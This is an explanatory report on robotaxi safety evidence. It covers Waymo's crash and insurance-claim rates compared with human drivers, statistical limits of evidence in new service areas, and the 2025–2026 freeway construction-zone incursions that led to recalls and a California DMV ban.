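Other operators don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead asked whether automated vehicles have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. Jang compared 828 crashes that occurred from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that reports to NHTSA, with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and used a language model to sort the written descriptions into types.

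Crashes in which one car turns across the path of an oncoming one made up 23 to 46 percent of their usual share among the driverless crashes, and single-vehicle crashes made up 19 to 56 percent of theirs. This is consistent with Waymo's rate data. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 97 percent fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, both larger than its overall reduction.

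Jang also looked at who hit whom in rear-end crashes. When both drivers are human, each crash has one who strikes and one who is struck, so the ratio is one to one. Robotaxis rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them, with an interval of 5 to 23. Excluding Waymo, the figure was 14, but with so few crashes the interval ran from 0 to 45.

A fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix of crash types, so the mix can't show whether driverless cars crash less. The sorting is also imperfect, because the model matched the crash type in NHTSA's structured data 74 percent of the time, and the finding about turning crashes can't be fully checked against that data. Jang does not break the results down by city, so here they mainly support the idea that driverless cars crash differently from human drivers.

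### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using liability claims, which people file when they think the other side owes them money, instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance, so Waymo's counts were 88 and 92 percent lower. Compared with drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, they were 86 and 90 percent lower.

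Insurance claims are the best available evidence about crashes for which Waymo might be responsible. Waymo also did better than newer cars, so its advantage doesn't come only from being compared with old cars that lack automatic braking. But the study counted only two injury claims, and Waymo helped with it. The figures also combine Phoenix and San Francisco with Los Angeles and Austin, and splitting them by city would leave almost no claims to count in each.

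### Objections to the figures

Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, and nobody outside the company has published an audit of them. Even the IIHS study depends on them. But the figures would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The reduction in injury crashes in Phoenix would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claims there. In San Francisco, the figure is about a tenth. The claimed total is also plausible for the size of the fleet. About 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, divided among 3,000 to 4,000 cars, comes to between 140 and 180 miles per car per day.

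Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash it includes, which makes its crash counts easier for outsiders to check. After two people contacted the company about its data in 2024, Waymo changed how it handled injuries of unknown severity and added several crashes to its count.

Other operators' safety is harder to judge because they publish less data. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 38 police-reportable driverless crashes in 2023 and Waymo had 16, but Cruise never published the mileage needed to tell whether its cars were more dangerous or just drove more. Waymo is still the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Its results therefore can't be extended to Zoox or Tesla. Nearly all the crash descriptions that IIHS researchers read in NHTSA's public data were at least partly redacted, and some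 were redacted completely. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes its president, David Harkey, as saying the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

Many robotaxi miles are driven with nobody in the car to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved a car with no one aboard. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. This suggests that the crashes themselves are rarer. But empty miles are worth less to the public. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would be double its rate over all miles, which would put it 43 percent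 below the human rate in Phoenix and 80 percent below it in San Francisco.

Waymo publishes no judgments about fault. The IIHS researchers judged that a Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 Waymo crashes. They relied on descriptions the operators wrote, so their judgments call for caution. Jang's model, using such descriptions, identified the robotaxi as the striking car in only 7 of the 26 crashes where point-of-contact data showed that it was. Still, biased descriptions can't explain Waymo's low crash total, because that total includes crashes regardless of fault.

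A robotaxi that brakes abruptly could cause a rear-end crash for which the other driver is blamed. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 out of 183. Human drivers would have had about 169, so Waymo had 48 percent fewer, a much smaller reduction than for most other crash types. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40 percent less often than they did human drivers, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. If the cars' braking does surprise the drivers behind them, that may explain why Waymo's advantage is smaller for these crashes, but it hasn't been enough to make the cars worse than the average human driver.

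These results don't establish that the cars prevent deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on ordinary streets, so they would have had roughly six over Waymo's 271.3 million. Waymo counted three serious crashes, including any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15 percent of the time by chance. Quartz (2026) also noted that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts. Waymo doesn't claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths, but it points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler. In the simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. That is some evidence, though it depends on how accurately Waymo simulated the other people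 involved.

Philip Koopman objects to comparing robotaxis with the average driver, and his objection applies to all these rates. Waymo replies that police records show which crashes involved alcohol, but that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues accept that the average driver is only one legitimate standard. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes in Phoenix, a careful driver would need to crash about three and a half times less often than the average driver there. In San Francisco, she would need to crash a tenth as often as the average driver by Waymo's benchmark, but about half as often by the one IIHS used.

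## Does a good record on old roads predict safety on new ones?

Waymo's crash record comes from streets it had already opened, and each expansion adds streets where its cars have driven very little. The record helps predict safety on the new streets only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. So far, Waymo's injury-crash rate has been about as low in new territory as elsewhere, but the counts are small. In a single new district, it would take decades for Waymo's cars to drive enough miles to measure the risk of a death.

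### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians usually treat crashes as a Poisson process. That takes three assumptions, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, spell out: two crashes practically never happen at the same instant, one crash doesn't make another more likely, and the expected number of crashes rises in step with the miles driven. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the chance of exactly k crashes in N miles is:

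P(k) = e^(−λN) × (λN)^k / k!

The chance of no crashes is therefore e^(−λN), which drops to 5 percent when λN is about 3. This gives the rule of three: after N miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/N. A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least one crash in those miles more than 95 times out of 100.

American drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a robotaxi fleet drives N miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/N. The fleet would need 214 million miles without a death to bring that limit down to the higher human rate, and 273 million to bring it down to the lower one. With one death the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so reaching the lower rate would take about 430 or 570 million miles.

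*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, made this calculation and arrived at 275 million miles. It concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to prove their safety by test driving. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, could cover 275 million in about 16 months.

Only part of the fleet drives in a new district, however. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 127,000 miles a day in Phoenix, or roughly 400 per square mile of service area. At that density, cars in the 55 square miles that Waymo added in Gilbert and Chandler would drive about 22,000 miles a day and take more than 30 years to reach 273 million miles.

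### The first million miles in a new district

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they can show sooner whether the cars are safe on new roads. At 22,000 miles a day, cars in a district like the one in Gilbert and Chandler would cover their first million miles in about six weeks. The table shows how many injury crashes might occur over those miles at the cars' Phoenix-wide rate (0.56 per million miles) and at the rate for human drivers there (1.95).

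| Injury crashes in the first million miles | Chance at Waymo's Phoenix rate | Chance at the human rate | 95% interval for the true rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 14% | 0–3.7 |
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 0.03–5.6 |
| 2 | 9% | 27% | 0.2–7.2 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 31% | 0.6–8.8 (for exactly 3) |

The intervals allow for error in both directions, which is why the upper limit for zero crashes is 3.7 and not 3.

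A record of zero or two crashes in a district is too little to distinguish Waymo's usual crash rate from the human one, because in both cases the interval includes both rates. A car no better than a human driver would have no crashes one time in seven. Two crashes is more than three times Waymo's usual rate, but a car as good as Waymo's Phoenix fleet would have two or more about 11 percent of the time. An operator that opened ten such districts should expect that in about one of them. IIHS had this problem in Austin, where it had only two crashes to analyze.

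A million miles of driving provides stronger evidence about safety where human drivers crash more often. In a district as difficult as San Francisco, human drivers would have about seven injury crashes over that distance, and the chance of their having none is about one in 800. If Waymo's cars drove their first million miles there without an injury crash, that would be good evidence that they were safer than human drivers, but not that they were as safe as on Waymo's older streets.

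If Waymo's cars in a Phoenix suburb crashed at the company's usual rate, showing that they were safer than human drivers would typically take between three and four million miles, or about five months. Showing that their crash rate was less than double Waymo's rate in the rest of Phoenix would take nearly 11 million miles, or about 16 months, and the service area might well have grown again by then.

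An early crash rate can change a lot as a company drives more miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles in three cities. That is about three crashes, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles. The rate has since settled at 0.67.

### Borrowing from the old record

Insurers have to set a price before a new area has any record, and they have an old method for it called credibility weighting. It blends the new area's own crash rate with the rate already established elsewhere:

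estimate = Z × r + (1 − Z) × m, where Z = w / (w + K)

Here r is the new area's own crash rate, m is the average rate across all areas, and w is the number of miles driven in the new area. Z, the credibility weight, starts at 0 and approaches 1 as those miles build up. K is the mileage at which the local record gets half the weight. It equals the average random variation within an area divided by the variation in true rates between areas. If true rates differ a lot between areas, K is small and the local record soon gets most of the weight.

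In the June 2026 insurance paper, Jang applied this formula to 648 Waymo crashes of every severity from June 2025 to April 2026. The weights ranged from 0.12 for Austin, with an estimated 7 million miles, to 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million. Those weights imply a K of about 56 million miles.

Suppose a new Phoenix suburb has two injury crashes in its first million miles. Its own rate is 2.0 per million miles, and the established rate is 0.56. With K at 56 million, Z is 1/57, or about 0.018. The estimate is 0.018 × 2.0 + 0.982 × 0.56, or about 0.59. The two crashes barely change the estimate, which seems about right because two crashes can easily happen by chance.

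Now suppose the suburb continues at the same rate and has 20 crashes in 10 million miles. Z rises to 0.15 and the estimate to 0.78, still well below half the human rate. But a fleet with a true rate of 0.56 would have 20 or more crashes over that distance only about once in half a million tries. Something would plainly be wrong in that suburb, and the formula would still average it out. An insurer can accept this because its losses also average out across cities. Someone deciding whether to keep serving the suburb needs a separate test for whether its crash count is unexpectedly high.

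The formula also doesn't account for how closely a new area resembles the old ones, which matters when the operational design domain shifts. To address this, Jang divided seven cities into cells about 460 meters across and described each by its road layout, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network then learned to place cells with similar human crash rates close together, which yields a similarity score between any two cities. Boston scored 0.87 with San Francisco, and Austin 0.91 with Phoenix. In Jang's fuller model, the estimate for a new city relies more on data from the cities it resembles.

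The less a city resembles the old ones, the wider the forecast, and the more its first miles count. Before any local driving, Jang's 95 percent interval for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 reportable crashes per million miles. For Miami it ran from 0.05 to 11.3, a range so wide that it is hardly a forecast at all. After an imagined first million miles with no crashes, the estimate for Miami fell to 0.30, and with three crashes it rose to 2.13. Denver's moved only between 0.65 and 1.76. (The forecasts are probably too low overall, because they leave out the effect of the current software version. Including it would multiply them by about six and bring them in line with the cities Waymo already serves.)

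Jang then left out each of Waymo's four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Assuming the same crash rate in every city gave very poor predictions, so the cities do differ. But the map-based similarity scores predicted crashes no better than a model that treated all the cities as equally alike. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to show reliably whether the scores help.

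Jang had to estimate the mileage for each city, which may be part of the problem. Waymo had driven 3.2 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 15.8 million by the following March. That is at least 12.6 million miles in the period, compared with Jang's estimate of 7.3 million. Using the higher figure would lower Austin's crash rate from 10.2 per million miles to less than 6.

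### Why experience might carry over, and why it might not

The best argument that a good record will carry over to new roads is that the cars share one driving system. Unlike a new human driver, who brings her own habits, a Waymo car new to Gilbert starts with what engineers learned from every other city. About 99 percent of the crashes in Jang's data involved the same software version. Each new city also adds odd junctions and local driving habits to the data, so the next one should bring fewer surprises.

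Waymo's injury rates fit this argument. Through June 2026 they ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 to 6.71 across the same five cities. If Waymo's true rate were the same in every city, chance alone would produce differences this large nearly one time in five. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in June 2026, thought the consistency across locations strengthened the company's conclusions.

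Simulation is the weaker half of the case. Engineers can simulate driving in a new district many times before a car goes there without a specialist, but they can only test situations they know to include. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed methods for reducing the miles of road testing needed. They found that every method had gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

The argument against transfer is mostly that testing can miss rare hazards. If a certain kind of junction or barrier would cause an injury once in 10 million miles, a million miles of testing would miss it nine times out of ten, and a record from places without it would not reflect it at all. Waymo had this problem with freeway work zones in 2026. Jang's similarity scores would probably miss such hazards too, because Jang trained them on where human drivers crash, and construction zones and emergency vehicles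 may trouble software far more than people.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has too few miles on them, and Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities it covers gets much snow. A good record on dry streets in Phoenix is therefore very little evidence of how safely its cars would drive on ice.

The software also changes between measurements. The Poisson formula assumes a constant rate, but a rate pooled since 2020 mixes many releases, some no longer in use. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. If one release ran on the whole fleet for a month, it would cover about 17 million miles and have around 11 injury crashes. That would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate but not a 25% increase.

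Waymo opened these cities after its own review judged them ready against twelve criteria. The good results there are therefore evidence about places that pass that review, and a company that expanded with less care couldn't count on the same results.

### What happened in the first months

Crash rates in the first months of each new area would be the most direct test. Waymo publishes running totals by city, so subtracting each total from the next gives a rough record for its two newest cities with published results. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the first detailed Austin figures to September 2025. The crash counts below are Waymo's published rates multiplied by its miles.

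| City and period | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, to September 2025 | 6.3 million | 4 | 0.63 |
| Austin, October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 3 | 0.68 |
| Austin, January–March 2026 | 5.1 million | 4 | 0.79 |
| Austin, April–June 2026 | 5.3 million | 0 | 0 |
| Atlanta, to March 2026 | 5.4 million | 5 | 0.93 |
| Atlanta, April–June 2026 | 3.2 million | 2 | 0.62 |

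Waymo's cars did far better from the start than human drivers, who have about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 6.5 in Atlanta. There were too few crashes to tell whether the cars did slightly worse than in Waymo's older cities. The five in Atlanta are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2 per million miles. The zero for Austin may also reflect a correction to an earlier count, since Waymo revises its data.

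The Bay Area is a better test of adding roads to an existing service, because its service area more than doubled in the year to June 2026. By September 2025, Waymo had 34 injury crashes there in 38.8 million miles, or 0.88 per million. Over the next nine months, it had 21 in 43.6 million miles, or 0.48 per million. In Phoenix, where the service area hardly changed, the rate fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Better software would presumably have helped in both places, so the Bay Area's larger drop is probably due more to easier suburban streets. The human benchmark also fell, from 7.9 to roughly 5.6 for the newer miles, which supports this explanation.

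The largest expansion in either market did not raise the injury rate. But that rate is an average for the whole Bay Area, and San Francisco's own streets presumably still account for much of the driving. The average could easily hide a higher injury rate in one suburb, and Waymo publishes no crash rates for single districts.

Across all operators, reported incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage more than tripled, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). This is weak evidence that a good record on old roads carries over to new ones, because companies had to report fewer minor crashes after June 2025 and the mileage is a guess based on Waymo's share of the market.

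Outsiders could test this much better using the cell-by-cell mileage that Waymo already publishes and the zip codes it gives for most crashes. They could group the cells by the month they opened and compare crash rates in the first six months with later rates. Pooling all the districts opened in the same year would help reach the roughly 11 million miles that a useful comparison needs. The results would still come only after people had started riding in the new areas, and they would cover injuries but not deaths.

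## Why were freeways opened to robotaxis in 2025 and closed again in 2026?

Waymo opened freeways to its riders in November 2025, when its service areas had grown too large to cross comfortably on ordinary streets. It stopped using them a year later because its cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo had tried to fix the problem twice in spring 2026. When it continued in the fall, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then ended freeway rides everywhere else.

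### What freeways add to a service area

San Francisco and San José are nearly 50 miles apart. A car averaging 60 mph on the freeway covers that distance in 50 minutes, while one averaging 25 mph on surface streets needs two hours. In greater Phoenix, the trip from the north of the city to Chandler is about 30 miles, which takes half an hour at freeway speed and about an hour on wide streets with traffic lights.

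In half an hour, a rider can go 12.5 miles at 25 mph or 25 miles at 50 mph, so doubling the average speed roughly quadruples the area she can reach. Real trips gain less because they start and end on ordinary streets. Still, a 330-square-mile service area is much less useful to riders if the far end is two hours away.

Slow trips also require more cars to serve the same number of people, because a robotaxi that takes two hours to reach San José can't pick up anyone else during that time. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained that the cars took longer than ordinary taxis to cross town, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Delays matter most to people with a flight to catch, and airports are among the places Waymo most wants to serve.

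Freeways are also the only direct roads between some places in the Bay Area. The Bay Bridge from San Francisco to Oakland, for example, carries an interstate. Waymo has permission to charge for rides in Oakland, but while its cars can't use freeways, it could serve the city only as a separate area or by a very long detour.

### Why freeways are hard to drive

A freeway is in some ways simpler than a city street, because it has no traffic lights, no oncoming cars and hardly any pedestrians. But unexpected events are harder to handle there, because cars are moving faster and have fewer ways to get out of danger.

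A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before the brakes come on plus the distance it needs to brake:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. At 65 mph a car travels 95 feet per second. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, and reaction times of 0.5 seconds for a computer and 1.5 seconds for an alert human.

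| Speed | Braking distance | Total for a computer | Total for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 30 feet | 48 feet | 85 feet |
| 45 mph | 97 feet | 130 feet | 196 feet |
| 65 mph | 202 feet | 249 feet | 345 feet |

On a wet road, where a car might brake at only 0.4 times gravity, the computer's total stopping distance at 65 mph rises to about 400 feet. A faster reaction helps, but at high speed most of the distance is braking, which software can't shorten much. A car at 65 mph also has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph, so it hits much harder if it can't avoid a collision.

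Stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. On a city street, a robotaxi that can't continue a trip can usually stop at the curb, or at worst block a lane of slow traffic. On a freeway, the shoulder may be narrow or missing, and a car stopped in a lane is an obstacle for drivers approaching at 65 mph. Remote assistance is also less useful there, because a car moving at 65 mph travels about 950 feet in the ten seconds a staff member might take to look at the camera images and answer.

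Road work makes all of this worse. Crews close lanes for a few hours, often at night, and move the closure along as they work, so a map drawn in the morning may be wrong by evening. They mark the closed lane with cones, and federal guidance allows up to 130 feet between cones where the speed limit is 65 mph. A car at that speed passes a cone about every 1.4 seconds and can drift between two of them without touching either. Human drivers know what the cones mean, but the software has to recognize a few small objects, spread over hundreds of feet, as a barrier.

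Police also change freeway rules without posting signs. In a traffic break, a Highway Patrol officer weaves across the lanes with lights on to slow the traffic behind, for instance so that a crew can clear debris ahead. Drivers are supposed to stay behind the patrol car, even though the lanes beside it look empty.

### From employee rides to the first recall

Waymo began driverless freeway trips with its own employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and in the Bay Area later that year. On November 12, 2025, it opened freeway trips to some of its public riders in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. It later added freeway trips in Miami and Austin.

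The first construction-zone entries that Waymo reported to federal regulators were in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them. Its Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents after launch, restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which Waymo described the defect.

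A month later, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area got into closed freeway lanes a different way. They drove between the cones that marked off a neighboring lane and into an area where crews were working. Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that he and his fiancée were riding in one of the cars that entered work zones that month, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

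The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo's Safety Board, which also approves launches, reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 cars able to use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns them all, so the recall meant a software update and no visits to a dealer. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the cars were to stay off freeways until the update was ready.

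Waymo started installing the update on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. However, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart only on July 29, and a day later KFYI's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a two-month pause in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The June return was therefore probably limited, with few cars or no public riders.

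### What the software got wrong, and why the fix did not last

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or": the software had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it had not recognized the construction zone. In the first case, a car may detect the cones but still swerve across them to avoid, for example, a truck braking sharply ahead, and enter a closed lane where there may be people on foot. In the second, the software treats the closed lane as open. The "and/or" wording leaves unclear how many of the cars made each mistake.

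To fix both faults, the new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better and rank them higher relative to other hazards. It was also supposed to slow the car down when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and to respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

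It did not hold. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts from Waymo's November recall documents, and the table compares them with the spring counts.

| Dates in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed lanes or zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | 6 | Freeway restrictions, better information about closures |
| May 18 | Bay Area | 7 | Freeway pause, recall and software update |
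| October 1 to November 6 | Includes US 101 near Burlingame | 8 | California's order |
| November 9 | Not given | 3 | California's order, second recall |

The 13 entries into closed lanes in the spring came within 38 days, and the 11 in the fall came within 40. The fix may still have lowered the rate, since Waymo had more cars by the fall and had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. But it was not enough, because about as many cars entered closed lanes after it as before.

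Waymo's description of the remedy suggests one reason. Most of the safeguards depended on the software detecting the construction zone, so a car that missed the cones would not slow down for them. The separate list of planned closures could catch some of these cases, but not when a crew closed a lane that wasn't on the list or started somewhere other than planned. Waymo said the fall entries happened in unusual circumstances, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. This is consistent with a fix that handled the closures engineers had already seen but failed on others.

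Waymo also had little chance to test the fix on the road. Five of the six Phoenix cars entered closures on one day, and all seven Bay Area cars did so on another. Because every car runs the same software, when one misses a closure, the next is likely to miss it too. The entries are therefore not independent events, which the Poisson formula requires, and it makes more sense to count the days on which they happened. There were three such days between April 11 and May 18, or about one every 13 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 38 days of freeway driving at the spring volume without an entry to be confident that the new software was any better than the old. It had 34 days between the first return on June 25 and the reports of the public restart, probably at a much lower volume, so it presumably relied mostly on simulation and closed-course tests.

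### The order of November 11

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco's airport. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol units that were running a traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A video of the incident spread widely online. The June update would probably not have helped on Interstate 280, because it improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and the news accounts don't mention one.

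The DMV acted on November 11, two days after the last three entries. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Employees therefore can't take driverless freeway rides in California either, although Waymo may still test there with specialists at the wheel. The order didn't become public until November 17.

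Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED that the company's driverless freeway trips were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, where workers and equipment are present. He noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May entries (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The recurrence probably mattered most, because the DMV had already accepted one fix and had less reason to accept the company's assurance about a second.

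The restriction stays until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company must also prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV gave no timetable and has not published a numerical standard for "reliably." Even if Waymo showed that its cars pass a thousand simulated closures, the DMV would still have to judge whether those simulations included the kind of closure that will cause the next problem.

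Waymo replied that the Burlingame entries "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents." It said it had taken public feedback seriously and was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway trips. In earlier disputes it had cited its overall record of 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

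By November 17 Waymo had also stopped freeway rides outside California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on surface streets continued everywhere, unlike in 2023, when the DMV took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand at intersections. Waymo had already sent out an update for the second problem. Rivers counts 4,488 cars in each recall, of both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, which seems to be the whole fleet. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, but that is the number from June and probably out of date. At the end of November Waymo still had no fix for the closed-lane problem and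 could only keep its cars off freeways. The DMV's order was apparently still in force in early December.

### A low average and one recurring failure

Waymo's overall record is much weaker evidence about freeways than the company's reply implies, because the 82 and 95 percent reductions exclude freeway driving. A good record on the streets of Tempe and the Mission District shows that the company can build a careful driving system, which makes it more likely that its freeway driving is careful too, but it can't show that the system handles cones at 65 mph.

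Even a freeway crash rate would miss this failure, because none of the 11 fall entries into closures ended in a crash. If the entries were independent, the absence of injuries would still be compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24 percent per entry. Several cars probably went through the same closures, so the evidence of safety is even weaker. The risk per entry may be very small if most of the cars drove along an empty closed lane far from anyone, but a regulator who waits for crash data to settle the matter may not get an answer until a car hits a road worker.

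Waymo's claim that the entries into closed lanes were "isolated" is harder to assess. Eleven is few compared with the number of freeway trips its cars must have made in 40 days. If, hypothetically, the fleet drove 5 million freeway miles in those 40 days, somewhat less than a quarter of all its driving, that would be about 2.2 entries per million miles. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would enter a closed lane about once in 38 years. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but nobody keeps a good count, so there is no human benchmark for comparison. Waymo's cars may do this no more often than people do.

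Robotaxis and human drivers arguably shouldn't be treated alike, because they make different kinds of mistakes. When a drunk driver drives through a line of cones, the drivers behind him don't follow. On April 19 and May 18, one robotaxi after another made the same mistake, and the fleet would have kept making it until someone at Waymo intervened. A crew that sees one robotaxi come through its cones has good reason to expect another. The risk also falls on people who never chose to ride in the cars, which is part of Philip Koopman's objection to judging robotaxis by averages.

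Closing the freeways also makes trips longer and sends riders through intersections, where most serious conflicts with other drivers arise. Some riders will take an Uber instead, and its human driver is probably more likely to crash. If Waymo's cars are much safer than people on freeways in every respect except this one, the order could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody can tell from the published data whether it does, but Waymo could publish its freeway miles and crashes to support the argument.

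Under Waymo's own method for approving launches, a good average doesn't excuse a recurring failure either. The committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the May entries, but the method seems to have failed when Waymo decided the cars were ready to return to freeways.

### A California order with effects in Phoenix

California's DMV has no authority in Arizona, and no Arizona regulator had acted against Waymo's freeway driving when the company stopped it there. The first entries on Waymo's federal list happened in Phoenix, seven months before California's order, but Arizona left the matter to Waymo, which dealt with it through its own committee.

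Waymo gave no separate reason for stopping freeway rides in Phoenix, but there are several plausible ones. Its cars run the same software in both states, so software that can't be trusted around traffic cones in Burlingame can't be trusted around them in Tempe either. If a car had killed a road worker in Arizona after a California regulator had called the same system an imminent hazard, Waymo would have had a very weak defense in court and in public. Two days after the order became public, Waymo also filed a federal recall, and its only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways everywhere.

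That recall makes it hard to tell how much California caused the pause in Phoenix. In May Waymo had paused freeway service in several states without any order from the DMV, and might have done so again. But it apparently kept its cars on the freeways after the Burlingame entries of November 5, since three more entered closed lanes on November 9. The timing suggests that the order, or the publicity around it, persuaded the company to stop everywhere.

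Arizona got some of the benefit of California's oversight without doing the work itself, but people in Phoenix lost a service because of a decision by California officials, who don't answer to them. This happened only because Waymo chose to treat the two states alike. An operator that drove only in Arizona would have faced no such order, and Arizona would have had to step in itself, as Governor Ducey did with Uber in 2018 after a death.

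The difference between the states will matter most when Waymo has a new fix. In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return to freeways in both Phoenix and San Francisco. It now has to convince the DMV before returning in California, but in Phoenix it still needs only the agreement of its own Safety Board. If it returns to Phoenix freeways while California is still reviewing the evidence, the fix will be tested first around Arizona's drivers and road crews.

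## What goes wrong that crash counts do not show?

A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. It can stall in front of an ambulance or drive past a school bus that is letting children off. It can also enter a closed freeway lane, which led to the order described in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's crash figures include such events only if they lead to a crash, which they usually don't. The largest of these failures came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Waymo designs its cars to ask a person for help or stop when they can't determine how to proceed. That works for one car at a time, but it can fail badly when hundreds of cars do it at once.

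### What a car does when it is unsure

When Waymo's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends remote assistance a question, such as whether the car is empty or how to get around an obstacle. Waymo explained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that the software usually settles the question before anyone replies. Otherwise, an agent trained for that kind of question answers, typically within seconds. The software then takes or rejects the advice, and the agent moves on to the next car.

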